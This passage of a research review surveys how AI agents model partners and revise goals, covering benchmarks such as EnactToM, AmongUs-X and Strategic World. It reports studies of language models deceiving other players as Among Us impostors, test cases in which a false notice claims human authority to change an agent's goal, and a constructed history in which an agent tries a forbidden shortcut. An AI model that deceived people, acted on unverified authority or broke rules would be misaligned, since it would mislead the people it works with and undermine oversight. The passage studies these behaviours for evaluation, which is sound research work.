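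A more serious problem is how the tasks were chosen. The pipeline normally accepted a task only if a target model failed it when secrets were kept private and solved it when they were all revealed. The coding agent also worked from examples of earlier tasks. About 90% of the examples for the hard half, and 80% for the standard half, were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed. Low scores are therefore partly a result of the design.

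Selection does not fully explain the lower scores on the hard tasks. Gemini-Pro, Gemini-Flash and o3 also scored lower on them, although their failures were not used to choose the coding agent's examples, so these tasks are harder for a range of models. But the researchers selected for failed actions, not failed answers, which could have produced much of the gap between acting and answering. The models answered questions much better in the hard half than in the standard half. In the standard half, the averages for acting and answering are almost equal, and four of the seven models solved tasks more often than they answered correctly.

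In an audit of 40 failed episodes, Juneja and colleagues attributed 37 to problems such as withholding a fact, messaging the wrong agent or asking a partner to enter a forbidden room. These failures are still useful examples of how teams of language models go wrong, but they do not show that models are generally better at answering than at acting. Their project page lists results for only the same seven models, none of which is a leading model of late 2026.

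### Are question-based benchmarks testing the wrong thing?

EnactToM builds on the argument by Riemer and colleagues that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken". Psychologists can test whether people predict a partner's behaviour without also testing whether they use the prediction, because we assume that they will. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption is unsafe for language models, whose answers to a question may have little to do with what they do next.

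In rock, paper, scissors, Llama 2 70B had a regret of 0.97 per round. Its regret would have been only 0.048 if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions. A newer model, Llama 3 70B, was told the opponent's actual next move and still had a regret of 0.238, almost three times that of the simple program that learned from scratch. Its difficulty was therefore not in predicting the opponent.

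A model can also act much better than it predicts. Against the simplest opponents, a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.074, although best replies to its own predictions would have given 0.544. Its regret rose to 0.906 against opponents that reacted to its earlier moves.

Riemer and colleagues answer several objections, including that a good agent should play the strategy that no opponent can exploit, which in this game means choosing at random. They agree that this makes sense when all the agents play optimally, but reply that people and most AI agents do not play optimally.

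Another objection is that some systems only inform people and leave the decisions to them. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind can be enough for such systems, but note that users often want a recommendation too. Given this concession, "broken" is too strong as a general verdict. A question-based test is reasonable for a system whose job is to answer questions, but it's a poor basis for deciding whether a system is ready to act.

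Riemer and colleagues concede that a little extra training would fix the problem in games this simple, but companies do not usually retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt during the conversation.

Later benchmarks do not always apply the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind in the same way. *DialToM* (2026) adopts it but tests functional theory of mind by having models forecast how a dialogue will develop. This is closer to a literal test under the original definition, because a forecast is a prediction about other people.

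A better comparison would use the same situations for both kinds of test. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, did this by asking models to create beliefs. Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe, falsely, that Ava is in the break room. The model can bring both of them into the room, send Liam out, and then move Ava elsewhere. In the matching question version, the model reads a story in which this happens and answers questions about who is where and who believes what. To pass either version, it has to get every part right. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involve false beliefs:

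| Model | Created the beliefs | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |

Three of these models answered much better than they acted, as Riemer and colleagues would expect. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so language models don't necessarily have this gap. It was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, who had first passed two simple screening tasks.

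The results still support testing both abilities. GPT-5 answered the questions correctly but failed to act correctly in 62 tasks, and did the reverse in 74. Its two averages were similar, but its success on a question did little to predict whether it could act correctly in the same situation. An important limit for research on teamwork is that the characters go wherever the model sends them and have no plans of their own. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can plan for what others will believe, but not whether it can adapt to a partner.

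A right answer also doesn't show how a model reached it. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on one such task to general mechanisms for detecting divergence, which need not be specific to minds. This is the scrub-jay objection applied to what happens inside a model.

### Choosing the same word without talking

A test can also make success depend on a partner's knowledge without any rooms, objects or messages. A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating because it stands out, like the 0.9 lever in the lever game. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) used this idea to test 14 language models. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and win if they choose the same word.

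In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which is related to both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor should realise this.
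- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", the only word that does not depend on either profession.

The instructions tell both players who knows what, so neither has to guess whether its partner is informed. A model that always chooses the word most closely linked to its own profession will sometimes fail, because the right word changes while the list stays the same.

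Each model played 90 games, covering ten scenarios, the three states of knowledge and three styles of instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time when at least one player was informed. Most other models did so in only about 20% to 30% of games when only one player was informed. When neither player was informed, most models almost always failed unless the instructions told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and even then they usually succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled in this condition without that instruction. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in about 6% of games.

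Rocca and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. When one player was uninformed, models often failed because they misjudged what the other player knew. When neither was informed, models most often chose the word linked to their own profession. In many other games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly but still failed to coordinate, which fits the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind.

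The test is promising, but the evidence is limited. Thirteen of the 14 models were small or medium-sized, so the results are weak evidence about leading models in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the best score, but it also wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning, so the scenarios may suit its own word associations. The test has not yet been tried on people, who might not agree that "bicycle" is the obvious choice. Each model also played only with copies of itself, so shared habits may have raised the scores.

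The informed player also has the harder task. When only the tailor is informed, a surgeon who thinks only about surgery will choose "scalpel" and be right, but the tailor has to set aside its own associations and consider what its partner doesn't know. Scoring the informed player separately, with a partner that always chooses the word for its own profession, would measure more clearly whether that player took its partner's ignorance into account.

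## Checking whether belief modelling explains good teamwork

An agent can pass even a careful test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. To find out how it passed, researchers can ask it about its beliefs during play, look for those beliefs in its network's internal activity, or remove or alter the part that models partners and see whether the score changes.

These checks can give conflicting results. In the box task, the tool moves in half of the episodes, and the focal agent can spend 4 points to tell its partner where the tool is. Suppose the agent records whether its partner saw the tool move. It can report the record when asked, and a researcher can find the record in its memory, even if the agent ignores the record and sends a message after every move. To test whether the agent uses the record, the researcher can reverse it, so that "saw the move" becomes "missed the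 move". If the partner sees half the moves, an agent that uses the record drops from an average of 9 points to 6.5, because it now informs its partner only when the partner already knows. An agent that ignores the record still averages 8, because it sends a message in half of the episodes whatever the record contains.

### Asking for beliefs during play

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) presents AmongUs-X, a test for language models based on the video game Among Us. Crewmates carry out tasks around a map, while one or two impostors try to kill them without being identified. When a player reports a body or presses an emergency button, everyone still alive discusses what they saw and votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win if they are no longer outnumbered or if time runs out.

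Mirakhor tested 21 models in 8,718 games. In 1,920 of these, one model played every role. In the other 6,798, one model played the crewmates and another played the impostors.

Players report their beliefs twice in each meeting, before anyone speaks and again just before the vote. Each player gives the probability that each other player is an impostor, and says how it is likely to vote. For 11 models with public weights, the test also measures the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word after the question "Is this player the impostor?" These probabilities could reveal a suspicion that the model would not state openly, for example because it is an impostor with a cover story.

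The answers and the game's own records produce eight measures:

- Detection is how close a player's beliefs are to the true roles.
- Deception is how much crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a meeting.
- Influence is how much the other players' voting intentions change.
- Volatility is how much a player's own beliefs change.
- Consensus is how far one side agrees on whom to eject.
- Alibi grounding is the overlap between the rooms a player claims to have visited and those it did visit.
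- Coordination is how well players on one side spread out over the map and support each other's stories.
- Viability combines progress towards the player's goal with how long the player survives.

Detection uses the average squared error of a player's beliefs:

Cᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ (bᵢ(j) − yⱼ)²

Here n is the number of players, bᵢ(j) is the probability player i assigns to player j being an impostor, and yⱼ is 1 if player j is an impostor and 0 if not. The detection score is 1 − Cᵢ. An impostor's deception score is the drop in crewmates' average suspicion of them during a meeting, so if suspicion rises from 40% to 55%, the impostor scores −0.15.

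Mirakhor then rated each model by how often it won in each role. Crewmate ratings correlated with detection at 0.81, but impostor ratings correlated with deception at only 0.22 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.42). When models played against themselves, every model's average deception score was negative, so crewmates usually left a meeting more suspicious of the impostors than before. Impostors still won about 26% of those games. They won 54% of games with two impostors and four crewmates, but only 6.5% with one impostor and four crewmates. Ranking models by wins would therefore be a poor way to tell which ones deceive well.

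The 0.81 correlation makes the detection result look more solid than it is. The correlation fell to 0.44 and 0.48 when Mirakhor used two standard rating systems that account for the opponent's strength.

The deception measure is also weak because it covers the whole meeting, including what witnesses say. An impostor could lie well and still end up more suspected than before the meeting, if staying silent would have raised suspicion further. The simulator makes lying harder by checking players' claims about where they were and flagging some to listeners as lies. Since no model reduced suspicion on average, these games can't show whether a good liar would win more often.

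Mirakhor argues that the stated beliefs are reliable because they are well calibrated, which means that of the players a model gives a 70% chance of being an impostor, about 70% are impostors. In games between different models, the average calibration error was at most 0.018. But only 2% to 6% of the players in that analysis were impostors. Under the rules, impostors make up at least 20% of the living players a crewmate has to judge, so the data seem to include something other than ordinary judgements. With so few impostors, a model could also get a low error by giving everyone a probability near zero. In self-play, the errors were 0.05 to 0.11 for stated beliefs and 0.22 to 0.42 for the yes-or-no question.

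Asking about beliefs can also change how an agent plays, because the question may prompt it to think about the other players. EnactToM avoids this by asking only after the episode. A tester who needs answers during play can run some games without the questions and compare the scores. Even then, the answers can only show that accurate beliefs and success are correlated, which might be because more capable models are better at both.

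### Reading beliefs from internal activity

An agent may have information about its partner that it cannot put into words. Researchers can look for this information with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a fact, such as the partner's speed, from the agent's internal activity.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, did this in Overcooked. Their agent was a recurrent network whose memory, called a hidden state, was 128 numbers that changed at every step. There were two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup, and partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions in each. The agent wasn't told these waiting times, but it could decide at every step which job its partner did. It was trained only on rewards for cooking, not for modelling its partner.

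The researchers tested the agent with new partners in five layouts. It made more soup than either an agent without memory or an agent trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving each partner the job that partner did faster.

They then trained probes to predict a partner's speed at one job from the agent's average hidden state up to a given moment. The data came from 46 partners, with 20 episodes per partner in each layout. The probes trained on 16 of those episodes and were tested on the other 4. At the start of an episode they did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy improved as the agent spent more time with its partner. It also depended on how the agent had been trained:

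| Training partners | Could the agent choose the partner's job? | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Yes | Highest |
| Always the same | Yes | Lower |
| Varied | No | Lowest |

Meeting many partners was therefore not enough, because the hidden state contained much more information about their speeds when the agent could also use that information to assign jobs. The title's phrase "only when it matters" slightly overstates this, because the probes' accuracy rose during the episode in all three conditions.

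This also shows why a successful probe doesn't prove that the agent uses the information. An agent that could not assign jobs had much less use for knowing its partner's speed, yet its hidden state still contained some information about that speed. This may be a by-product of remembering the kitchen. For example, a slow partner leaves finished soup in the pot for longer, so an agent that remembers the pot also stores some information about its partner. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of this information is present before training.

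Changes in behaviour are better evidence that an agent uses information about its partner. In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step episode. The first partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, and the second was the opposite. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent had the new partner spend most of its time serving. The agent's hidden state also came to resemble its state in episodes where it had worked with that kind of partner from the start.

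The agent adapted, but this doesn't prove that the information found by the probe caused the change. To test that, a researcher could copy the hidden state from an episode with a fast server into one with a slow server. If the agent then assigned jobs as if its partner were fast, this would show that its choices depend on the copied state. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which an agent starts an episode with its memory of an earlier one with the same partner.

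Replacing the partner can also serve as a test without any access to the network. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues do this in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Their measure is

Δᵢⱼ = Jᵢᵢ − Jᵢⱼ

where Jᵢᵢ is the agent's return when it plays a whole episode with partner i, and Jᵢⱼ is its return when partner j takes over halfway. If the agent has built up a model of partner i, that model should be wrong for partner j, and the return should fall.

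The researchers compared agents trained with five different partner pools. The agents with the largest average drop, 32.8 points, also did best with unfamiliar partners. Those trained with the pool that had the most varied behaviour did slightly better after a switch and worst with unfamiliar partners. Across the five pools, the rank correlation between the drop and success with unfamiliar partners was 0.7, but about 12% of random orderings of five items would give a correlation at least that high.

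A small drop in score is also hard to interpret, because it could come from an agent that quickly updates its model of its partner after the switch or from one that never modelled its partner. Recording the score at each step would distinguish these cases, as would checking whether the agent treats the two partners differently.

### Removing or altering the partner model

Some agents have a separate component for modelling partners. Researchers can remove it and measure the change in score, which is called an ablation. An early example with language models is Hypothetical Minds, which Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tested in 30 Melting Pot scenarios. The agent guesses another player's strategy in words, such as "always defects", and uses each guess to predict what that player will do next. Each guess has a value V, which changes after every prediction:

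V ← V + 0.3(r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a guess once its value reaches 0.7. A value that starts at 0 takes four correct predictions in a row to reach that threshold, and one mistake then lowers it to 0.23.

Hypothetical Minds beat other language-model agents in most scenarios. Ablations indicated that checking and refining its guesses about the other player was important in the complex ones. But removing the component also removes a lot of computation, because with the standard settings it calls the language model eight times per decision until a guess scores 0.7. A fair ablation would give the reduced agent the same number of calls to use in some other way.

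An ablation also can't show that a component works by modelling minds. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues built an Overcooked agent that chooses between several specialist policies (*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026). They grouped 10 training partners by how well the partners played with each other, and trained one specialist for each group. They also trained networks to predict partners' intentions, such as picking up an onion. One general network learned from all the groups, and each of the others learned from a single group. During play, the agent finds the single-group network whose predictions are closest to the general network's, and uses that group's specialist.

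In six of seven layouts, this agent did at least as well as a single policy trained with all 10 partners, and it did so in all seven when each cook could see only part of the kitchen. Its score fell when the researchers removed either the selection step or the grouping. In the Counter Circuit layout, it gained more than the single policy did as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75. A single policy may learn behaviour that is only acceptable with every partner, whereas this agent can select a different specialist for each kind of partner.

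But Ni and colleagues also replaced the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, such as moving left, and the average score was similar. The agent has to recognise what kind of partner it has, and it can apparently do this almost as well from movements as from intentions. The ablation is therefore good evidence that choosing between specialists helps, but weak evidence that the choice works because of theory of mind.

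### Partners who reason at different depths

Researchers can also alter an agent's model of its partner instead of removing it. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) varies how deeply agents reason about each other. A depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. A depth-1 agent assumes its partner is at depth 0, and a depth-2 agent assumes its partner is at depth 1.

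In the simplest game, two agents start with the same choice, then choose A or B for 15 rounds and score 5 points whenever their choices differ. A depth-0 agent switches in response to its partner's last choice. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. A pair succeeds only if exactly one agent switches, so two depth-1 agents fail in every round, even though both are reasoning about their partner.

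Mu and colleagues also tested agents in a grid where two players have to get past each other and in a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The table averages both ways of seating each pair:

| Depths of the two agents | A-or-B game, points out of 75 | Grid, steps (limit 30) | Overcooked, steps (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23 | 96 |
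| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 29 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6 | 50 |

Pairs did well only when their reasoning depths differed by one. Deeper reasoning by itself gave no advantage, since pairs with depths 0 and 1 did at least as well as pairs with depths 1 and 2.

The researchers then built an adaptive agent that predicts its partner's action at all three depths and tracks which predictions are right. It scored at least 70 points in the A-or-B game with every fixed partner. But two copies of the version that always uses the most accurate depth scored 0 together, because they kept changing at the same time. A version that chooses between depths partly at random averaged 68 when paired with a copy of itself.

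These tasks make depth look more important than it is because they are symmetrical and have few good solutions. When Mu and colleagues added a third option to the game and made the agents' choices more random, pairs at equal depth scored between 41 and 59 points, and one pair whose depths differed by one scored 47. In Overcooked with a mixture of partners, the two adaptive versions averaged 48 and 49 steps, while an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no explicit model of its partner's reasoning, averaged 49.

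### Prompting a group to consider others

The simplest way to alter a language model agent is to change its prompt. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2026) ran 600 experiments in which ten agents each guessed a number and tried to make the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see each other's guesses, and they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 55, the total is too low when everyone guesses 5 and too high when everyone guesses 6. To succeed, the agents have to guess different numbers, for example with five guessing 5 and five guessing 6.

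Riedl compared a plain prompt, a prompt that gave each agent a personality, and a prompt that also asked each agent to consider what the others might do. With the third prompt, agents settled into more distinct and lasting roles, and the group's behaviour became more stable. Yet success rates were similar with all three prompts.

Riedl found that groups did better when their members pursued the same goal and contributed in different ways. But the third prompt didn't clearly raise the success rate, so better organisation doesn't necessarily make a group more successful. The prompt's effect also depended on the model. It produced strong coordination in GPT-4.1, Llama 70B and Gemini, but Llama 8B largely failed, and a Qwen model couldn't settle on an action because it was uncertain what the others would do.

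### When explicit modelling is worth adding

An agent can gain from a partner model only if information about the partner would improve its choices. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three Overcooked layouts by giving an agent its partner's actual next action and intention. The study compared this agent with several that had to infer this information, and asked those agents what their partner thought they were trying to do. All the agents used Qwen3-8B, a small model.

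| Change to the agent | Average score | Correct about the partner's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 41.7% |
| Prompt to consider the partner | 96.4 | 40.0% |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 98.7 | 44.0% |
| Adaptive reasoning depth | 98.9 | 45.7% |
| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 | 46.7% |
| Training to represent the partner's reasoning internally | 106.7 | 52.3% |
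| The partner's actual next action and intention | 117.7 | Not tested |

The true information added 23.0 points, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The prompt added only 1.7, probably because it did not make the agent's beliefs about its partner more accurate. The adaptive method from Mu and colleagues added 4.2, but its closest competitor, which took a majority vote over three attempts at each decision, added 4.0 without any special attention to the partner.

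The most successful method, ToM2Vec, trains the agent to predict a compressed version of its partner's reasoning and never rewards it for the game score. It added 12.0 points and also helped when the partner was GPT-5.4, which the agent had not trained with. The agent's beliefs and play improved together, which is encouraging but doesn't show that better beliefs caused the better play. Replacing the agent's prediction during play with one made for a different partner would test whether the agent relies on that prediction.

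Explicitly modelling a partner is therefore most promising when different partners need different responses and the agent can find out which kind of partner it has and act on what it learns. It adds little when one policy suits every partner, when simple behavioural cues are enough to choose a response, or when extra computation of any kind would help as much. It hurts when the agent acts on a wrong model of its partner, as when two depth-1 agents each wait for the other to switch. The prompt to consider the partner may also have done some harm in Cramped Room, where the average fell from 90.0 to 86.7, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

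## Testing whether agents revise their goals

An agent with an accurate model of its partner still has to decide whether to change its own goals, and the right decision depends on the reason for changing. If a partner turns out to want something different, the agent should work out which of its own goals it can still achieve. If the person in charge changes the objective, the agent should drop the old one, even when it has nearly finished. If agents choose their own goals, they have to find compatible ones. These situations need separate tests, because an agent that obeys new instructions promptly may still be bad at judging when cooperation is worthwhile.

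### When a partner's goals are unknown

Most research on ad hoc teamwork assumes that working together is always the best choice. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, drop that assumption. They describe each situation with three sets of goals:

- G_own, the goals that earn the focal agent a reward;
- G_solo, the goals that one agent can achieve alone;
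- G_team, the goals that earn at least one teammate a reward.

The goals worth pursuing are then

G* = G_own ∩ (G_team ∪ G_solo)

Suppose small fruit takes one agent to collect and large fruit takes two. The focal agent wants apples and plums, and its teammate wants plums and oranges. Small apples and plums of either size are worth pursuing for the focal agent, but large apples are not, because the teammate has no reason to help collect them.

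An agent can make three kinds of mistakes. It can pursue something that gives it no reward, such as an orange. It can be too collaborative, waiting beside a large apple for help that won't come. Or it can be too independent, picking small plums when its teammate would help with a large one. Excessive independence lowers its reward because cooperative goals always give higher rewards in this study.

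Taylor-Davies and colleagues summarise an agent's flexibility with the cooperativity difference. They calculate the percentage of the agent's chosen goals that need two agents, first with a teammate that shares all its goals and then with one that shares none, and subtract the second percentage from the first. An agent that always seeks help and one that never does both score 0. But an agent with percentages of 90% and 40% gets the same score as one with 60% and 10%, although the first agent is too collaborative and the second too independent, so testers should report both percentages.

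The study used two games. In the first, two agents have to meet in a corner of a grid. Each corner is worth 1 or 0 to each agent, and a tile in the centre gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. The second game is a version of Level-Based Foraging with three kinds of fruit. In both games, each agent displays a noisy signal of its goals.

The researchers' own method, GRILL, first learns how to pursue goals by imitating recorded behaviour, which it sorts into goals without being told what they are. It then learns by reinforcement which of those goals to pursue. GRILL earned more reward than ordinary reinforcement learning and two methods that model teammates, though the differences in the corner game were small when the agents shared at least one goal.

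When the agents shared no corner, those using each method in the corner game sometimes went to a corner where no teammate would come. Agents using ordinary reinforcement learning chose the right tile less than 30% of the time. Noisy signals don't explain these errors well, because an agent that rounded each signal to 0 or 1 would misread it only about 1% of the time. The payoffs do encourage agents to risk a corner, since a corner has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that a teammate will join exceeds 20%. A designer could raise that threshold by making the centre tile more valuable.

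In the foraging game, GRILL chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time. It never pursued worthless fruit and almost never waited for help that could not come. But when cooperating would have been better, it acted alone slightly more often than the other methods did. Total reward alone would not have shown this weakness, because GRILL's was higher than theirs.

Adding a component that predicts the teammate's actions raised GRILL's return in the foraging game by 5.5% when the signals were clear, 95.2% when they were very noisy and 142.6% when there were none. These percentages are relative to plain GRILL's return, so they may grow partly because that return falls as the signals get worse. Still, the pattern fits the earlier evidence that a partner model helps most when the agent can't get the same information more easily.

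The study tested whether agents choose suitable goals more than whether they revise them, because each agent's goals stayed fixed during an episode. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) uses Overcooked partners that change strategy partway through. It measures the belief–action gap, the share of all decisions in which an agent has correctly identified what its partner is doing but does something that doesn't complement it. The paper's agent interrupts its current activity only when the partner's actions contradict its estimate of what the partner is doing. This greatly reduced the gap and needed about a tenth as much replanning as rule-of-thumb methods. Counting replans is useful because an agent that starts afresh at every step will notice changes promptly but may never finish anything.

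### When the objective changes partway through

Kim and colleagues built their testbed, Strategic World, to track how a change of objective passes through a team of agents. Suppose three agents are repairing a water network when the authorities decide that delivering bottled water is more urgent. One agent replies "Understood" but keeps repairing. Another keeps repairing because it has lost contact and never heard about the change. Their actions look the same, and if both eventually make their deliveries, the final result won't show the wasted work.

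The testbed therefore records six events separately:

1. The objective changes.
2. An agent receives notice of the change.
3. The agent acknowledges the notice.
4. It adopts the new objective as its own plan.
5. It passes the notice on to its teammates.
6. It starts work on the new objective.

Acknowledging the notice of a changed objective, adopting the new objective, passing it on and working towards it each take a turn, so an agent that sends an acknowledgement before starting work may run out of time. The agents never see the true objective, and feedback on their work shows only whether the task advanced. In some early trials, the feedback also showed whether the work suited the current objective. Kim and colleagues excluded those results because an agent could have detected the change without reading the notice.

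There are six kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | What happens | What a good team does |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Delivery replaces repair, and only one agent receives the notice | Adopts the new goal and spreads the news |
| Retained constraint | The goal changes, but some earlier duties and a ban on shortcuts remain | Switches goals without dropping the duties or the ban |
| Condition | The usual route closes, but the goal stays the same | Changes its route and keeps its goal |
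| False authority | An unverified notice claims human authority to change the goal | Ignores the notice |
| Membership | One agent joins and another leaves | Informs the newcomer and takes over abandoned tasks |
| Partition | One agent loses contact during the change and later reconnects | Makes sure the agent catches up |

Each disturbance has six possible timings, which gives 36 cases. Scripted teams served as control runs. In the most efficient team, the agent that first heard the news told everyone before doing anything else. This team completed 35 of the 36 cases within 18 steps and all 36 within 36 steps, so every case can be completed.

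Another scripted team acknowledged the notice, adopted the goal and informed teammates, in that order, before working. It completed 24 cases by the short deadline of 18 steps and 34 by the long one, so most of its failures at the short deadline came from lack of time. A tester who had used only that deadline might have mistaken them for an inability to adapt. The two remaining failures involved changes in team membership, where the only informed agent can leave before telling its teammates.

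Kim and colleagues also wrote three histories by hand that would receive the same simple score despite failing for different reasons. In each, one agent receives and acknowledges the new objective. In the first, that agent continues the old repair. In the second, a teammate who never received the notice continues it. In the third, an agent tries a forbidden shortcut on the new task and the simulator blocks it. All three end in failure, with one acknowledgment and no required tasks completed. The first team needs an agent that acts on what it knows, the second needs better communication, and the third needs an agent that respects the rules. Because the histories were constructed, they show that a simple score can hide these differences, but they don't measure how often this happens.

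### A language model that failed without any change

Kim and colleagues then put a small language model, Qwen3 4B, in control of all three agents. It completed 15 of the 18 required tasks when nothing changed and only 9 when the objective changed. The model never completed a whole episode in either condition, and it wasted turns on finished tasks and on tasks that belonged to other agents. The same mistakes may explain its failures after the change, so the drop isn't clear evidence that it failed to revise its goals. The three runs in each condition were also identical, so they provide little more evidence than a single run.

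Short tests of single operations were more informative. When told exactly what to do, the model acknowledged a notice, adopted a new goal, passed on a message and rejected an untrusted notice in every trial. When it had to acknowledge a notice, adopt the new goal and pass on the message in sequence, it acknowledged the same notice three times instead of moving on to the next step.

The researchers next gave a language model more help: a local work board that listed its tasks and progress, and a filter that removed pointless or forbidden choices. The model then completed two episodes with unchanging goals and passed all nine checks of single operations and sequences, which justified testing it with changing goals. In a trial run, it started its own deliveries before messaging both teammates about the new goal, so the researchers added a guard that held back its work until it had sent both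 messages.

Each team had one language model and two scripted teammates. The guarded controller completed all four new settings, while the version without the guard completed one. Versions with a general reminder to coordinate or with advice about routes completed none. The guard forces the agent to send its messages first, so the result is evidence that late messages were causing failures, not that the model had learned to coordinate. Four settings are too few to estimate how reliable the guard is.

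### When old requirements keep their influence

Tests with a single agent can show whether it keeps pursuing an old goal, without the added problem of informing teammates. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same final tasks in two ways, either stating the task directly or letting it emerge from a conversation in which the user replaced some requirements and withdrew others. They included a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would lower the model's grade.

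The models fully solved 58% to 64% of tasks when given them directly, and 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes. Conversation length explains little of this drop, since average scores were 0.778 for direct requests, 0.734 after equally long conversations without changes, and 0.469 after conversations with changes. But the models received the whole task at the start of the conversations without changes and piece by piece in the others, so some of the loss could come from having to assemble the task.

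*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against that explanation. On 30 web-browsing tasks, it compared giving all the requirements at once with adding them gradually without withdrawing any. Across five models, gradual delivery improved 32% of the results and worsened 28%. So having to piece a task together does not always lower scores, although browsing may differ from the coding, mathematics and other tasks in the conversation study.

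*DynaRev* also shows how to time a change: the user revises the request when the agent reaches a milestone that any successful attempt must reach, such as seeing the search results. If the change came at a fixed step, a fast agent might already be comparing flights while a slow one was still searching. The first milestone came on average 57% of the way through the original task, but the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points, so no fixed percentage would have matched it well.

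In the full set of 181 tasks, the models' immediate behaviour was appropriate after about 67% to 69% of revisions, but they satisfied every requirement in only 28% to 43% of tasks. These figures are not directly comparable, since a task contains about seven requirements. An appropriate immediate response only weakly predicted success on the same revision. The models eventually satisfied 59% to 72% of the requirements in revisions where their immediate response was appropriate, compared with 47% to 70% where it was not.

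### Response time when some agents never respond

A test of goal revision should measure how long agents take to change course, but an average that leaves out failures can be misleading. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers who changed their minds without fully announcing it. An agent that never asked questions had the fastest average reaction time in the comparison, 4.2 turns, but it succeeded after only 45.9% of changes. The most successful agent took 10.1 turns and succeeded after 53.3%. The reaction times included only successful episodes, so the changes an agent missed did not raise its average.

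An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Two teams of ten agents have ten steps to respond:

| | Agents that respond | Average time of those that respond | Average if the others count as 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 3 of 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Team B | 9 of 10 | 5 | 5.5 |

Team A looks faster only if the tester leaves out the seven agents that never responded. Kim and colleagues therefore keep every eligible agent in the record, meaning every agent active at some point between the change and the deadline. If an agent never responds, they mark its response time as censored and note whether it left, never received the notice, or received it and ran out of time.

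Counting a missing response as ten steps is reasonable for an agent that stayed until the deadline, but unfair to one that left after a single step. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, handles both cases. It estimates the share of agents that have not yet responded by step t as

S(t) = Πₖ (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

where k runs over the steps up to t, nₖ is the number of agents still present that have not yet responded, and dₖ is the number that respond at step k. An agent that leaves counts only until its departure. The method assumes that agents that left would have responded like those that stayed, which is doubtful if the team removes its slow members.

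The tester also has to choose when to start timing. Timing from the moment the objective changes measures the whole team, including its communication, so a tester who wants to measure one agent has to start when that agent receives the notice. In one of Kim and colleagues' membership cases, no agent ever started the new work. One had adopted the new goal but then left, and the other two never received the notice. The team failed completely, but there is no evidence in the record that any individual agent was slow.

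Results also depend on which event counts as recovery. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) records how long an agent takes to acknowledge a new goal, to first use a relevant tool and to achieve the goal. But it counts a change as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges it and doesn't transfer the user to a human. On airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, yet Claude had the higher task score, 69.9% to 59.5%. Both models are old now, but their reversed ranking shows why acknowledgment is a poor measure of task performance.

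### False instructions and lasting constraints

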